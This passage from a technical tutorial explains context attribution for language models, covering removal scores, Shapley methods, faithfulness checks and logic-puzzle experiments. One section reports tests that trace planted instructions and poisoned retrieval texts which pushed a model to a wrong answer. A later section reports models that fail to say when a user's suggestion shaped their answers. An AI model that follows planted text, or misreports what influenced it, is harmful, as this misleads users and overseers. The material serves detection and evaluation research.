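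*TracLLM* also changes the Shapley calculation by averaging only the largest increases, such as the top 20%. For each of Mara's two premises, keeping only the larger of its two increases gives a score of about 0.97 in the strike version and 0.98 in the late-shift version, instead of 0.49. Important texts therefore stand out more, but their scores no longer add up to the joint effect.

The paper reports tests of these methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using planted text that caused a wrong answer. In one test, an instruction to give that answer appeared at five random places in a long document. In another, the attacker added five false texts per question to a large database, and the system retrieved 50 texts from it. The table gives precision (the share of the selected texts that came from the attacker) and the average time in seconds for one dataset from each test.

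| Method | Planted instruction: precision | Seconds | False texts: precision | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 | 0.24 | 32.5 |
| Shapley values without the search | 0.68 | 455.9 | 0.82 | 152.2 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 | 410.7 | 0.83 | 179.5 |
| Each text alone | 0.94 | 4.2 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 | 0.89 | 144.2 |

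Leave-one-out did badly because when one planted text was removed, any of the others could generally still produce the wrong answer. TracLLM did better than ContextCite and ordinary Shapley values with a similar amount of computation, so its search improved the results.

But giving the model each text alone worked almost as well in about 1% of the time. This tests sufficiency, and it takes little compute because each pass covers only one short text. For a model with P parameters, N passes over T tokens each take 2PTN operations, as many as one pass over the whole context, plus those needed to repeat the question and response each time. Leave-one-out takes N − 1 times as many.

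Scoring each text alone works well for these attacks because one planted text is usually enough. It can miss texts that are needed together, such as the premises in the late-shift version of Mara's story, but leave-one-out detects those. Running both tests takes little more computation than leave-one-out alone, and together they detect both repeated texts and texts that are needed together. Neither test finds two facts that are needed together when each has a duplicate elsewhere.

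### Using a smaller model

AttriBoT's other main shortcut is to calculate the scores with a smaller model from the same family. The large model generates the response, and the smaller one only measures how the probability of that response changes after each removal. Since the computation required is proportional to the number of parameters, replacing a 70-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion-parameter one reduces it almost ninefold, and using a 1-billion-parameter one reduces it 70-fold.

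On HotpotQA, Liu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter model's sentence scores correlated at 0.94 with those of Llama 3.1 70B, and the 1-billion-parameter model's at 0.88. Models from other families, such as Mistral 7B, were generally somewhat worse stand-ins for Llama 3.1 70B.

Even when the correlation is high, the smaller model's scores are only an estimate of the large model's. The large model probably learned more facts in training, so it may answer without a passage that the smaller model relies on. The passage would then get a high score although the large model's answer didn't depend on it. This error would especially mislead an analyst trying to find out whether the large model used the context.

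A safer approach is to shortlist segments with the smaller model and score only those with the large one. Liu and colleagues considered a sentence important if its score from the 70-billion-parameter model was unusually high compared with the others in the same text. The texts had 41 sentences on average, and the smaller model's 10 highest-ranked sentences included 85% of the important ones. A shortlist of 10 would leave out the other 15%, so a longer one is safer when missing an important sentence would have serious consequences.

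The shortcuts can be combined. In the 4,000-token example, scoring paragraphs first with a 1-billion-parameter model takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than one pass of the 70-billion-parameter model over the text. Liu and colleagues measured speed-ups of more than 300 times over plain leave-one-out, which made scoring the context about 30 times faster than generating the response.

Liu and colleagues report that a 300-fold speed-up lowered mean average precision by 10% on HotpotQA. This measure is high when a ranking puts the right sentences near the top, and here the right sentences were those that people had marked as supporting the answer. The figure therefore measures agreement with human judgment, not with the large model's exact removal scores. They found that the shortcuts preserved agreement with the human annotations better than agreement with the model's own scores.

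Liu and colleagues tested texts averaging about 1,200 to 4,100 tokens, because they needed exact leave-one-out scores for comparison and these were impractical to compute for much longer texts. The errors may be larger on long inputs, where a coarse search discards more text and facts are more likely to be repeated. Exact leave-one-out also misses repeated facts, so this comparison doesn't penalize a shortcut for missing them. Liu and colleagues recommend removing duplicates from the input before scoring it. But this changes the input, so if the aim is to explain a response the model has already given, it is better to treat the duplicates as one segment.

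### Estimating all the scores from random combinations

AttriBoT's shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy. Liaw and colleagues developed a method that has one if the model meets a condition called stability. The number of model calls this method needs depends on how accurate the scores must be, but not on the number of segments.

The method gives each segment a weight from 0, when it is fully present, to 1, when it is fully removed. The response's log-probability then becomes a function of these weights, and a Taylor expansion approximates it near the full input:

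log-probability without segment i = value with full input + first-order term + second-order term + …

An ordinary gradient gives the first-order term for every segment at once. It omits the higher-order terms, so it can be a poor estimate of the effect of fully removing a segment. Computing those terms directly would take too long, since n segments have n² second-order coefficients, n³ third-order ones, and so on.

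Leave-one-out needs only a few of these coefficients. For the second-order term of segment i, it needs the coefficient that pairs i with itself, written Tᵢᵢ. Liaw and colleagues estimate it as follows:

1. Draw a random number gⱼ for every segment j. These are complex numbers that average zero.
2. Run the model forward and backward with derivatives in this random direction. One call gives the sum of Tᵢⱼgⱼ over all j, for every segment i.
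3. Multiply the result for segment i by the complex conjugate of gᵢ. Over many draws, the products involving other segments average zero, and what remains averages Tᵢᵢ.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, discard the most extreme results and average the rest.

The same calls also provide estimates for the higher-order terms. Because some segments have much noisier estimates than others, the method identifies these and removes them one at a time to get exact scores. This combination of random estimates, called sketches, and exact removals gives every score to within an error proportional to ε, with a chosen probability, using this many calls:

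O(√log(1/ε) / ε)

Halving the permitted error takes slightly more than twice as many model calls. Doubling the length of the text doesn't change the number of calls, though each one takes longer. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method limited to the same kind of model calls can do better by more than a constant factor.

Stability requires the coefficients to shrink quickly at higher orders. For the guarantee to hold, the overall size of the order-r coefficients must be at most α/4ʳ for some number α, and the error in each score is then at most ε × α. If α is 5 and ε is 1/16, scores can be wrong by up to 0.31. The result is most useful if α stays small as the text gets longer, which may not happen for a long contract or proof where many clauses change one another's meaning.

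The formula also omits large constants. With the settings in the proof, an ε of 1/16 and a 99% chance of success require about 19,500 calls, so the guarantee is no help for an input with fewer segments than that. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, so the method may work with far fewer calls in practice.

Each call also takes more computation than a forward pass, because it includes a backward pass and carries several orders of derivatives through the model. The analyst needs access to the model's internals to compute these derivatives and to apply the weights inside every attention layer. A weight of 1 is equivalent to blocking attention to a segment, so the scores can differ from those obtained by deleting it.

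Liaw and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.2-1B with one prompt of 12 short passages. The question asked what colour a coating turns when heated, and only the seventh passage contained the answer. They identified that passage from its gradient, scored it exactly, and used sketches for the other 11. With that passage kept in place, the estimated coefficients shrank over the four orders measured, as stability requires. The sketches also varied less than those from an earlier technique when both used the same number of calls.

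Each trial used eight sketches and one exact removal, compared with 12 removals for ordinary leave-one-out. Since a sketch takes longer than a removal, Liaw and colleagues acknowledge that removing all 12 passages one at a time may be faster.

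## Checking a ranking before relying on it

A ranking can mislead even when its scores are exact. It may depend on an accident of wording, on damage that deletion did to the text, or on a mistake in the code. The checks below, simplest first, all concern faithfulness, which is how well an explanation matches what the model relied on, rather than what looks reasonable to a reader.

### Repeating the analysis

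An analyst can start by changing something that shouldn't matter and scoring the segments again. For example, they could reword the input without altering its meaning, divide it differently, or replace segments with filler instead of deleting them. It's best to make one change at a time, because otherwise a new ranking could have several causes. Rewording should leave the probability of the target output about the same. If it doesn't, the wording matters, and the two rankings explain different predictions.

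Spearman's rank correlation, the usual way to compare rankings, treats every position alike. Swapping the top two of Mara's five sentences gives a correlation of 0.90, and so does swapping the last two, although only the first swap changes the main conclusion. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* instead uses rank-biased overlap, which compares the top one, the top two, the top three and so on. At the paper's setting, each comparison counts half as much as the one before. Swapping the top two sentences lowers the overlap score from 1 to 0.50, while swapping the last two lowers it only to 0.98.

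The spread of each segment's scores shows which differences to take seriously. Suppose that over five rewordings, the sentence about the brother scores between 0.12 and 0.31 and the sentence about the rain scores between −0.05 and 0.06. These ranges don't overlap, so the sentence about the brother reliably matters more. If they overlapped a lot, it would be better to report a tie.

Stability isn't enough, though. A method that always put the first sentence on top would be perfectly stable.

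### Planting sentences with a known effect

An analyst can check a ranking by adding a sentence that shouldn't matter, such as "The kitchen walls were blue", and comparing the other scores with its score. The added sentence should rank near the bottom, and real sentences that score no higher are hard to distinguish from irrelevant text. Moving it to several positions shows whether position alone affects the score. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) looks for such biases using data in which neither particular words nor their positions predict the label. If a method still gives higher scores to certain words or positions, the bias probably comes from the method.

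This control can't detect the damage that deleting a real sentence may do to the text around it, because removing the added sentence about the blue walls restores the original story, which reads naturally.

An analyst can check a ranking by adding a sentence that should decide the model's output and seeing whether it ranks first. The added sentence should change the answer rather than support the existing one. The model already gives "Mara could not get in" a probability of 0.80, so even a sentence that made this output certain would score only log 1 − log 0.80 = 0.22, well below the scores for the keys and the locked door. The analyst can add "A neighbour let Mara in" and use "Mara got in" as the target output. If the sentence raises that output's probability from 0.10 to 0.90, its removal score is log 0.90 − log 0.10 = 2.20.

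Leave-one-out passes this test almost automatically, because removing the planted sentence undoes the insertion. A failure so points to an error in the procedure, such as removing the wrong span. The test is more informative for gradients, smaller stand-in models and coarse searches. The test also becomes hard for leave-one-out if the analyst plants the sentence several times, for the reasons shown in the tests with duplicated context.

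Zhou and Shah (2022) built the known effect into the model in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. They gave film reviews random labels, so that the original text no longer predicted the label, and then altered each review according to its label. A classifier trained on these reviews could do well only by using the alterations. In one version they added a word such as "terrible" or "excellent", and in another they added a short sentence of praise or criticism. In a third they changed small words throughout the review. For example, every article became "a" for one label and "the" for the other.

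The table gives each method's precision. If a review contained five of the relevant words, precision is the fraction of those five that the method ranked in its top five.

| Method | Added word | Added sentence | Changed small words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Random order | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

Leave-one-out always found the added word but did worse than the gradient on the small words. Redundancy is the likely reason, since the third version changed 27% of the words on average.

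*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) also plants known clues, and reports that settings that earlier work had dismissed sometimes found these clues better than the recommended settings did. Testing a method on the model in question is therefore more reliable than going by its reputation.

### Removing the top-ranked segments together

Single scores don't show whether the top of the ranking accounts for the prediction as a group. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, define two measures for this. For a set R of top-ranked segments:

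comprehensiveness = p(output | full input) − p(output | input without R)

sufficiency = p(output | full input) − p(output | only R)

A good set of segments has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Some later papers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so it's worth checking which convention a paper uses before comparing scores.

Here are three pairs from Mara's story, again with invented probabilities. The full story gives the target output a probability of 0.80.

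| Pair | Probability without it | Probability with only it | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and locked door (top two) | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Brother and locked door | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Rain and time of arrival | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.68 |

The top two sentences do best on both measures. They still leave a gap of 0.19, mostly because the model also uses the sentence about the brother.

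Removing a lot of text often weakens a prediction regardless of what the text says, so these numbers need a comparison. For a long input, the analyst can draw 100 random sets of segments with about as many tokens as the top-ranked set. If the top-ranked set has higher comprehensiveness than 95 of them, its high rank is unlikely to be due to chance. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that removal tests can be unfair to methods when the amount of information lost differs between them, which is why the sets should be similar in length.

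DeYoung and colleagues also report results for random rankings. They average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens to avoid depending on one cutoff. On film reviews, LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random rankings.

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses much the same test. It replaces prompt sentences with filler tokens in order of rank, without restoring any, and plots the probability of the output after each step. A smaller area under the curve counts as greater faithfulness, and the paper's own method scored best in all 40 comparisons.

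### Why removal tests favour removal methods

Zhou and Shah prove that no method can score higher than leave-one-out on two common measures. The first is how often removing the top-ranked word changes the label. The second is the rank correlation between a method's scores and the effects of removing each word separately. Leave-one-out scores are those effects, so the correlation for leave-one-out was 1.000 in their tests, compared with 0.527 for LIME. These results don't show which method explains the model better.

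Joint removal gives leave-one-out less of an advantage. Its comprehensiveness was 0.509 on film reviews, behind LIME at 0.682, probably because LIME fits its scores to inputs with many words missing. But a method can also aim directly at the joint test. Subtracting sufficiency from comprehensiveness cancels the full-input probability:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = p(output | only R) − p(output | input without R)

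Zhou and Shah searched for the word order that made this difference largest on average as R grew one word at a time. The resulting rankings reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740. They argue that anyone who accepts the measure should search directly for the ranking that scores best on it. The search also did fairly well on other tests. Removing words in the order it found changed the label after 25.2% of the words, compared with 28.1% for LIME and 40.6% for leave-one-out. But its precision on the changed small words was 0.60, slightly below LIME's.

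*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a developer can also improve both scores by manipulating the model's confidence, without changing its predictions or explanations on the original inputs. High scores are therefore weak evidence when they come from someone who could tune the model to the test.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines faithfulness only relative to a stated family of changes to the input. The scores must predict the effects of those changes, and the model must have been trained on inputs changed in that way. Removal scores for most models fail the second condition. That condition seems too strict for auditing a finished model, but it's a good reason to state conclusions narrowly. A removal experiment can show that deleting a sentence halves the probability of the answer, but concluding that the model based its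 answer on that sentence goes beyond the result.

Evidence about a ranking avoids circularity when it depends on something the ranking method can't compute from the input and the model. Planted words meet this condition because only the experimenter knows which words were planted. Independent judgments about whether a passage supports a statement also meet it, provided the analyst is clear about what those judgments measure.

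### When people mark different evidence

People who mark the evidence in a text pick out corroborative sources, which support the prediction, not contributive ones, which caused the model to make it. A ranking's agreement with their annotations therefore measures plausibility, or how convincing the explanation looks to people. AttriBoT's agreement with human annotations is evidence of plausibility.

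DeYoung and colleagues' results show that a method can do better on one of the two properties and worse on the other. Attention agreed with human-marked evidence better than gradients did in six of the seven datasets, but had lower comprehensiveness in all seven. Neither method removes any input, so this comparison also avoids part of the circularity problem. The differences were often small, and the models did poorly at the task on two datasets, so the consistent direction is stronger evidence than any single number.

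A model's written explanation can also omit something that influenced its answer, and an expert might still find the explanation reasonable. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a language model to make realistic edits to questions, then compares how the edits change models' answers with the reasons the models give. On one medical question, two models' explanations frequently omitted the patient's mental status on arrival, even though it had a relatively large effect on their answers.

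When a removal ranking disagrees with human marks, the analyst shouldn't adjust the ranking to fit. If a segment that nobody marked ranks high, the model may be relying on something irrelevant, which is often what the analyst hoped to discover. Deleting the segment may also have damaged the text, or the annotators may have stopped after finding enough evidence, so the segment is worth rereading for support they missed.

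A marked segment may rank low because it is redundant, which joint removals and the whole-context check help to test. It may also rank low because the model did not use it, even though it is good evidence.

### Detecting unsupported statements

If removal scores track reliance on the context, they should tend to be low for statements that the context doesn't support. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* tests this on answers written from supplied passages. The main benchmark, RAGTruth, provides 600 answers in which people marked the unsupported text.

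The simplest detector applies the whole-context check to each sentence of an answer and flags any whose average log-probability per token hardly changes. A fuller version also removes five chunks of the context one at a time and trains a small classifier on the results, the sentence's length, and how unlikely its words are.

The table compares these detectors, run with a 14-billion-parameter scoring model, against three alternatives. MiniCheck is a fact-checking model trained on labelled examples, and the judge is a language model asked whether the context supports each sentence. Each figure is the chance that a method rates a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing would score 0.5.

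| Method | RAGTruth | Meeting summaries | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| With and without context | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Fuller version | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| ContextCite | 0.736 | 0.699 | 0.668 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Language-model judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The removal signal is moderately informative. On RAGTruth it scores higher than a measure of how unlikely the words are, which scored 0.657, but clearly lower than the judge. Adding the removal features to weaker verifiers raised their scores by 0.03 to 0.07, but didn't improve the judge or the version of MiniCheck that reads the full context.

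The method's main attraction is that it needs little computation. With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, the simple detector still scored 0.717 on RAGTruth using about 1/47 of the judge's computation. But MiniCheck, a trained fact-checker, scored 0.831 with less than twice the small detector's computation. The simple detector is therefore most useful when no trained fact-checker suits the subject.

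Removing the chunks one at a time improved detection only slightly, but it also identified a likely source for each sentence. Three annotators examined 120 supported sentences and judged that the chunk whose removal caused the largest drop fully or partly supported the sentence in 82.5% of cases. On a larger sample scored by an automatic judge, the figure was 88.1%, compared with 16.4% for a random chunk from the same context. This is good evidence that leave-one-out finds relevant text, and the judgments don't depend on removal.

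The detector doesn't show which text the original model used, because none of the scoring models had written the answers. It can also flag a supported sentence when two chunks contain the same support or when the scoring model knows the fact from training. That prior knowledge probably explains much of the weakness on short factual answers, though the experiment also cut off part of the input in about a quarter of those cases. The detector can miss an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the context, because removing the context can make that sentence less likely too. The paper recommends using the detector to choose what a person should review, not to delete sentences automatically.

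### Training models to predict removal effects

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that removal effects are neither mostly noise nor determined by the text alone. Nobody could predict the effects for new inputs if they were mostly noise. If they depended only on the text, any capable model could predict any other model's removal effects about equally well.

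In one experiment, researchers added a hint, such as "The answer is B", to multiple-choice questions and recorded whether a model's answer changed when they removed it. They then trained a copy of the model and a different model on the same 12,642 results. For new questions, each had to predict whether removing the hint would change the original model's answer and what that answer would be without the hint. The table shows how often each model's prediction was entirely correct.

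| Predictor | Predicting Qwen3-8B | Predicting Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained copy of Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 56.7% |
| Trained copy of Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% | 63.8% |
| Untrained copy of the same model | 8.9% | 8.1% |

A copy of each model predicted that model best, so the removal effects reflect something specific to the model. Removing the hint changed Qwen3-8B's answer on about two-thirds of the test questions, but without training, the model predicted a change on only 8.6% of the questions.

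A copy could achieve high accuracy without insight into how the hint worked. It could ignore the hint, answer the question itself, and report that answer, which the original model would probably also give. The task is also narrow, with one short hint in a known place and four possible answers. Li, Guo and colleagues advise checking such self-descriptions against experiments when the stakes are high.

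Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested a more practical version, in which a model had to end its answer by naming the supplied information it relied on, or by writing "none". To determine which response was correct, they removed the information and asked the question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the answer it suggested when it was present, but in at most one of the four repeats without it. They counted it as not influential if that answer still appeared in at least three of the repeats, or if the model hadn't originally given it.

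Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 when reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced their answers. The score averages accuracy on cases where the suggestion was influential and cases where it wasn't, so guessing would score 0.50. Most of the models rarely reported an influence. GPT-5 mini listed the suggestion as an influence in 71% of the cases where it was one, but also in 65% of the cases where it wasn't.

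Training on the removal results raised the scores of four open models from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the training labels, the trained model stayed at chance, so learning the format alone doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement carried over only partly to new kinds of information, and training only on user suggestions made the models worse at reporting other kinds of information.

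Even after the full training, Qwen3-8B was wrong about one response in six, mostly because it mistook agreement with a suggestion for dependence on it. An analyst could use such statements to decide which segments to remove first, but would still have to remove them. Both studies also treat the removal results as the correct answers, so they can't show whether removal is the right way to measure reliance.

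## Removing premises from a logical argument

An analyst checking a ranking of segments rarely knows which ones the prediction should depend on. Synthetic logic puzzles are useful because a program generates them from formal rules and records every proof, so the analyst knows in advance which premises a correct answer needs. Because the facts are invented, a model can't have learned them in training. Removing a sentence leaves a shorter puzzle of the same kind, so the objection that removal creates unnatural inputs is much weaker here than for film reviews.

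The proof shows only which premises the answer logically depends on. A model can reach the right answer without relying on those premises, and removing them is a way to test whether it does.

### The RuleTaker experiment

Clark, Tafjord and Richardson (2020), in *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language*, trained RoBERTa to judge whether a statement follows from a short list of facts and rules in simple English. For example, "Bob is green" follows from "Bob is big", "Big people are rough" and "All rough people are green". Any statement that doesn't follow from the list counts as false (the closed-world assumption). Their model, RuleTaker, answered about 99% of new questions correctly, with proofs up to five steps deep.

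Clark and colleagues then ran leave-one-out on the 5,904 provable statements in the half of the test set that had no negation. The puzzles averaged about 19 sentences, and removing each sentence in turn gave 113,978 shortened puzzles. They recorded whether the answer flipped from true to false, rather than the drop in log-probability.

| Sentence removed | Number of removals | Correct result | How often it occurred |
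|---|---|---|---|
| Needed for the proof | 20,549 | Flips to false | 81% (16,654) |
| Irrelevant | 93,232 | Stays true | Over 99% |

The count of needed sentences leaves out 197 removals from questions that the model had answered wrongly to begin with.

Each flip can be treated as a claim that the removed sentence is needed, and these claims can be graded against the proof. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that were needed, was 98.7%. Recall, the share of needed sentences that were flagged, was 86.9%. F1 was 92.4%, although the paper's introduction gives 94%. Irrelevant sentences outnumbered needed ones by more than four to one, so even a small rate of false flips could have made precision poor.

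These are averages over questions, so a short proof counts as much as a long one. The 81% is calculated over all removals, which gives long proofs more weight. Since it is lower than the average recall, the model probably missed a larger share of the premises in longer proofs.

In one example, proving the conclusion "The lion visits the rabbit" requires four of the 20 sentences in a puzzle about animals.

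| Sentence removed | What no longer follows |
|---|---|
| The lion is red | The lion is young |
| Red things are young | The lion is young |
| The lion is cold | The lion meets both conditions for visiting the rabbit |
| If something is cold and young then it visits the rabbit | Being cold and young leads to a visit |

Removing any of these four sentences flipped the model's answer, and removing any of the other 16 left it unchanged. The irrelevant sentences included "The cat is young" and "The cat visits the rabbit", so sharing words with the conclusion wasn't enough for a sentence's removal to flip the answer.

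### What a missed premise means

Another of the paper's examples went badly. The conclusion "The squirrel is green" needs five sentences:

1. The lion eats the squirrel.
2. If something eats the squirrel then it is rough.
3. All rough things are young.
4. The lion sees the squirrel.
5. If something sees the squirrel and it is young then the squirrel is green.

Only two of the five removals of a relevant premise flipped the answer. Removing an irrelevant rule, "If something is green then it is big", also flipped it, so precision was two-thirds (two of three flips) and recall was two-fifths.

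This explanation fails as a reconstruction of the proof, because more than half the proof is missing. It may still be exactly right about what the model needed. The model answered "true" without those three sentences, so it didn't need them for that answer. In that case, the removal experiment exposed a mistake in the model's reasoning, since the model accepted a conclusion that no longer followed.

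An analyst explaining a prediction usually wants to know which premises the model needed, so leave-one-out isn't necessarily at fault when it misses a premise. But checking only whether the answer flips is a coarse measure. RuleTaker answers "true" whenever a single number it computes is above zero, and recording that number would distinguish premises the model ignored from premises whose removal only made it less confident.

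Some evidence suggests that the model really did skip conditions. Clark and colleagues also tested it on hand-written puzzles about electrical circuits, where its accuracy fell to 76.7% on the most complex set. Almost all the errors they examined there involved the conclusion of a rule whose conditions weren't all met. This happened particularly when a rule's conditions were about one thing and its conclusion was about another. The rule about the green squirrel has this form, since its condition is that the lion is young and its conclusion is about the squirrel. They suggest that similar cases were very rare in the training data. A model with this weakness would also tend to keep answering "true" after a premise is removed.

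The experiment also covers only one trained model and one artificial style of English. When people rephrased the facts and rules in their own words, the model scored 66.6% without further training, so its 81% flip rate might not hold for ordinary prose.

### Several proofs of one conclusion

Suppose Bob's puzzle also contains the sentence "Bob is rough". There are now two proofs that he is green:

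- Bob is big, big people are rough, and all rough people are green.
- Bob is rough, and all rough people are green.

Removing "Bob is big" leaves the shorter proof intact, and removing "Bob is rough" leaves the longer one. Only the rule that rough people are green appears in both proofs, so only removing that rule would change a perfect reasoner's answer. If the puzzle also stated "Bob is green", no single removal would change the answer, and leave-one-out would find no premises.

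Clark and colleagues count a sentence as needed only if every proof uses it. That is the fair standard for a method that removes one sentence at a time, but their F1 of 92.4% therefore doesn't count the premises that the method misses because a second proof works without them.

To make a conclusion fail, the analyst has to remove at least one sentence from every proof. In Bob's case, removing both "Bob is big" and "Bob is rough" is enough. Because the program supplies all the proofs, the analyst can pick such groups directly instead of searching for them. A search for sufficient input subsets would find only one of the two proofs, because they share a rule.

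When a conclusion has a second proof, removing a premise can also show which proof the model depended on, something the logic alone can't show. If removing "Bob is big" flips the answer while "Bob is rough" is still there, the model depended on the longer proof and failed to use the shorter one.

### Negation and missing facts

*PROVER* (Saha, Ghosh and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model that outputs a proof along with its answer. The paper also raised two objections to leave-one-out, one of which is that it doesn't work when a puzzle contains negation.

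Without negation, removing a sentence can only make statements unprovable. Logicians call such reasoning monotonic. But these puzzles use negation as failure, so "Arthur is not abnormal" counts as true if nothing proves that he is abnormal. Removing a sentence can then make a new statement true, which makes the reasoning non-monotonic.

Removing a premise can make a false statement true when the rules contain negation. One of Clark and colleagues' test puzzles has the rules "If someone is a bird and not abnormal then they can fly", "If someone is a bird and wounded then they are abnormal" and "If someone is wounded then they cannot fly". Colin is a wounded bird, so "Colin can fly" is false. Removing "Colin is wounded" makes it true. Clark and colleagues left puzzles with negation out of their removal experiment for this reason.

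The objection is right about their definition of a needed sentence, but the experiment still works. A logic program can solve each shortened puzzle, and the analyst can compare its answer with the model's. A sentence is then needed if removing it changes the *correct* answer, in either direction. The sentence about Colin's wound would count as needed for the answer "false", which is sensible.

Removing sentences can't test whether a model relies on the absence of a statement. For example, "Arthur can fly" is true partly because the text doesn't include a statement that Arthur is abnormal, so there is no sentence to delete. Saha and colleagues represent this absence with a special node in the proof. To test reliance on it, an analyst would have to add a sentence, such as "Arthur is an ostrich", and check that the answer becomes false.

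Most answers of "false" have the same problem, even without negation. A statement that doesn't follow from 19 sentences won't follow from 18 of them either, so removing one never changes a correct model's answer, and the experiment identifies no sentence as important. Clark and colleagues tested only provable statements. PRover handles unprovable ones by showing where the attempted proof fails. The closest equivalent for removal is to add the premise that seems to be missing and see whether the answer becomes "true".

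### A set of premises or a chain of reasoning

Saha and colleagues also object that leave-one-out produces only a set of premises. In the lion example, it returns four sentences without showing that two of them establish that the lion is young and that this conclusion combines with the other two. PRover predicts which sentences belong to the proof and how they connect.

An analyst can recover some of this structure by changing the target output. Running leave-one-out again on "The lion is young" should flag only "The lion is red" and "Red things are young". Both are among the four sentences behind the original conclusion, which suggests that the lion's youth is an intermediate step. But the model answers the two questions separately, so the extra run doesn't show that it worked out the lion's youth on the way to the original answer.

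A generated proof has a similar limitation. PRover computes its answer and its proof from the same internal representation, but it doesn't derive the answer from the proof. On questions that needed five steps, it answered 99.3% correctly but produced a completely correct proof for only 65.1%, so about a third of the questions got a right answer with a wrong proof. The errors were usually small, with about six of seven connections correct on average, but even a perfect proof wouldn't show that PRover used it to reach the answer. Removing premises tests whether the answer depends on them. PRover also had to learn from worked proofs, which are rarely available for ordinary arguments.

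Saha and colleagues applied leave-one-out to two models and report that it identified exactly the right set of needed sentences for 78.1% of questions with PRover and 74.5% with RuleTaker. Precision was 98.7% for both models, and recall was 87.2% for PRover and 86.9% for RuleTaker. PRover's answers responded slightly better to missing premises, perhaps because it had trained on proofs. These results don't compare PRover's written proofs with leave-one-out, so they don't show which gives the better explanation.

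### When the right answer becomes "unknown"

Bao, Fu and Witbrock (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Fusion*, deleted rules from similar puzzles, each with several questions. BERT and two small language models, Qwen2 and TinyLlama, answered every question correctly when the puzzles were complete and when a redundant rule was missing. When an essential rule was missing, BERT answered every question correctly in 29.5% of puzzles, and each of the other two did so in 25%. GPT-4o, a much larger model from 2024, scored 78.9% before an essential rule was deleted and 81.8% after. These two figures may count single questions instead of whole puzzles, so they can't safely be compared with the others.

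Bao and colleagues also checked the puzzles with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. They sampled 20 statements that they had labeled as becoming false after an essential rule was deleted, but Lean could not prove any of them false. In classical logic, a statement with no proof may still be true, so the correct response to a missing premise is "unknown" rather than "false". Anyone running this test therefore has to tell the model whether to answer "unknown" or "false" when a statement can't be proved.

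Most tests on recent models use word problems, where the right response is to point out the gap. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a formal definition. Let P be the premises, Q the question, and F(P, Q) the set of answers that follow from the premises. Removing premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise problem if:

|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P without Pᵢ, Q)| ≠ 1

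After the removal, the problem no longer has exactly one answer. Fan and colleagues removed one number from each of 582 school mathematics problems and one premise from each of 58 competition problems, and checked by hand that the problems had become unsolvable. The table shows how often four models declined to answer or asked for the missing information, and the average length of their responses to the school problems.

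| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, premise missing | Declined or asked, school | Declined or asked, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 15.4% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 3.8% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason at length handle missing premises worse than other models. This was true of most models they tested, but o1 is a reasoning model and had the highest rate on the school problems. All of these models are now old, but the response lengths are still instructive. Removing a premise more than doubled the length of DeepSeek-R1's responses even though it usually gave a definite answer, so the removal had a large effect that the final answer alone wouldn't have shown.

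A model can depend on a premise and still answer without mentioning that it is missing, so dependence on a premise and reporting its absence need separate tests. Suppose a problem says that pens cost £2 and Tom buys six, and the analyst deletes the price. If the model still answers £12, it may have seen the problem in training or guessed the price. If it answers £6, it has assumed a price of £1. In that case, the probability of the original answer, £12, has presumably fallen a lot, so the price has a high removal score even though the model never mentions that the price is missing.

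### Noticing the gap and answering anyway

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, checked whether models recognized the missing information in their written reasoning as well as in their final answers. Their questions came from Fan and colleagues' collection and from AbstentionBench. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes AbstentionBench as pairing unanswerable questions with answerable ones, so that a model can't score well by always declining to answer.

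| Model and condition | Reasoning recognizes the gap | Final answer declines |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| The same, told to check for missing information | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| The same, trained to judge answerability first | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| The same, told to check for missing information | 72.8% | 65.8% |
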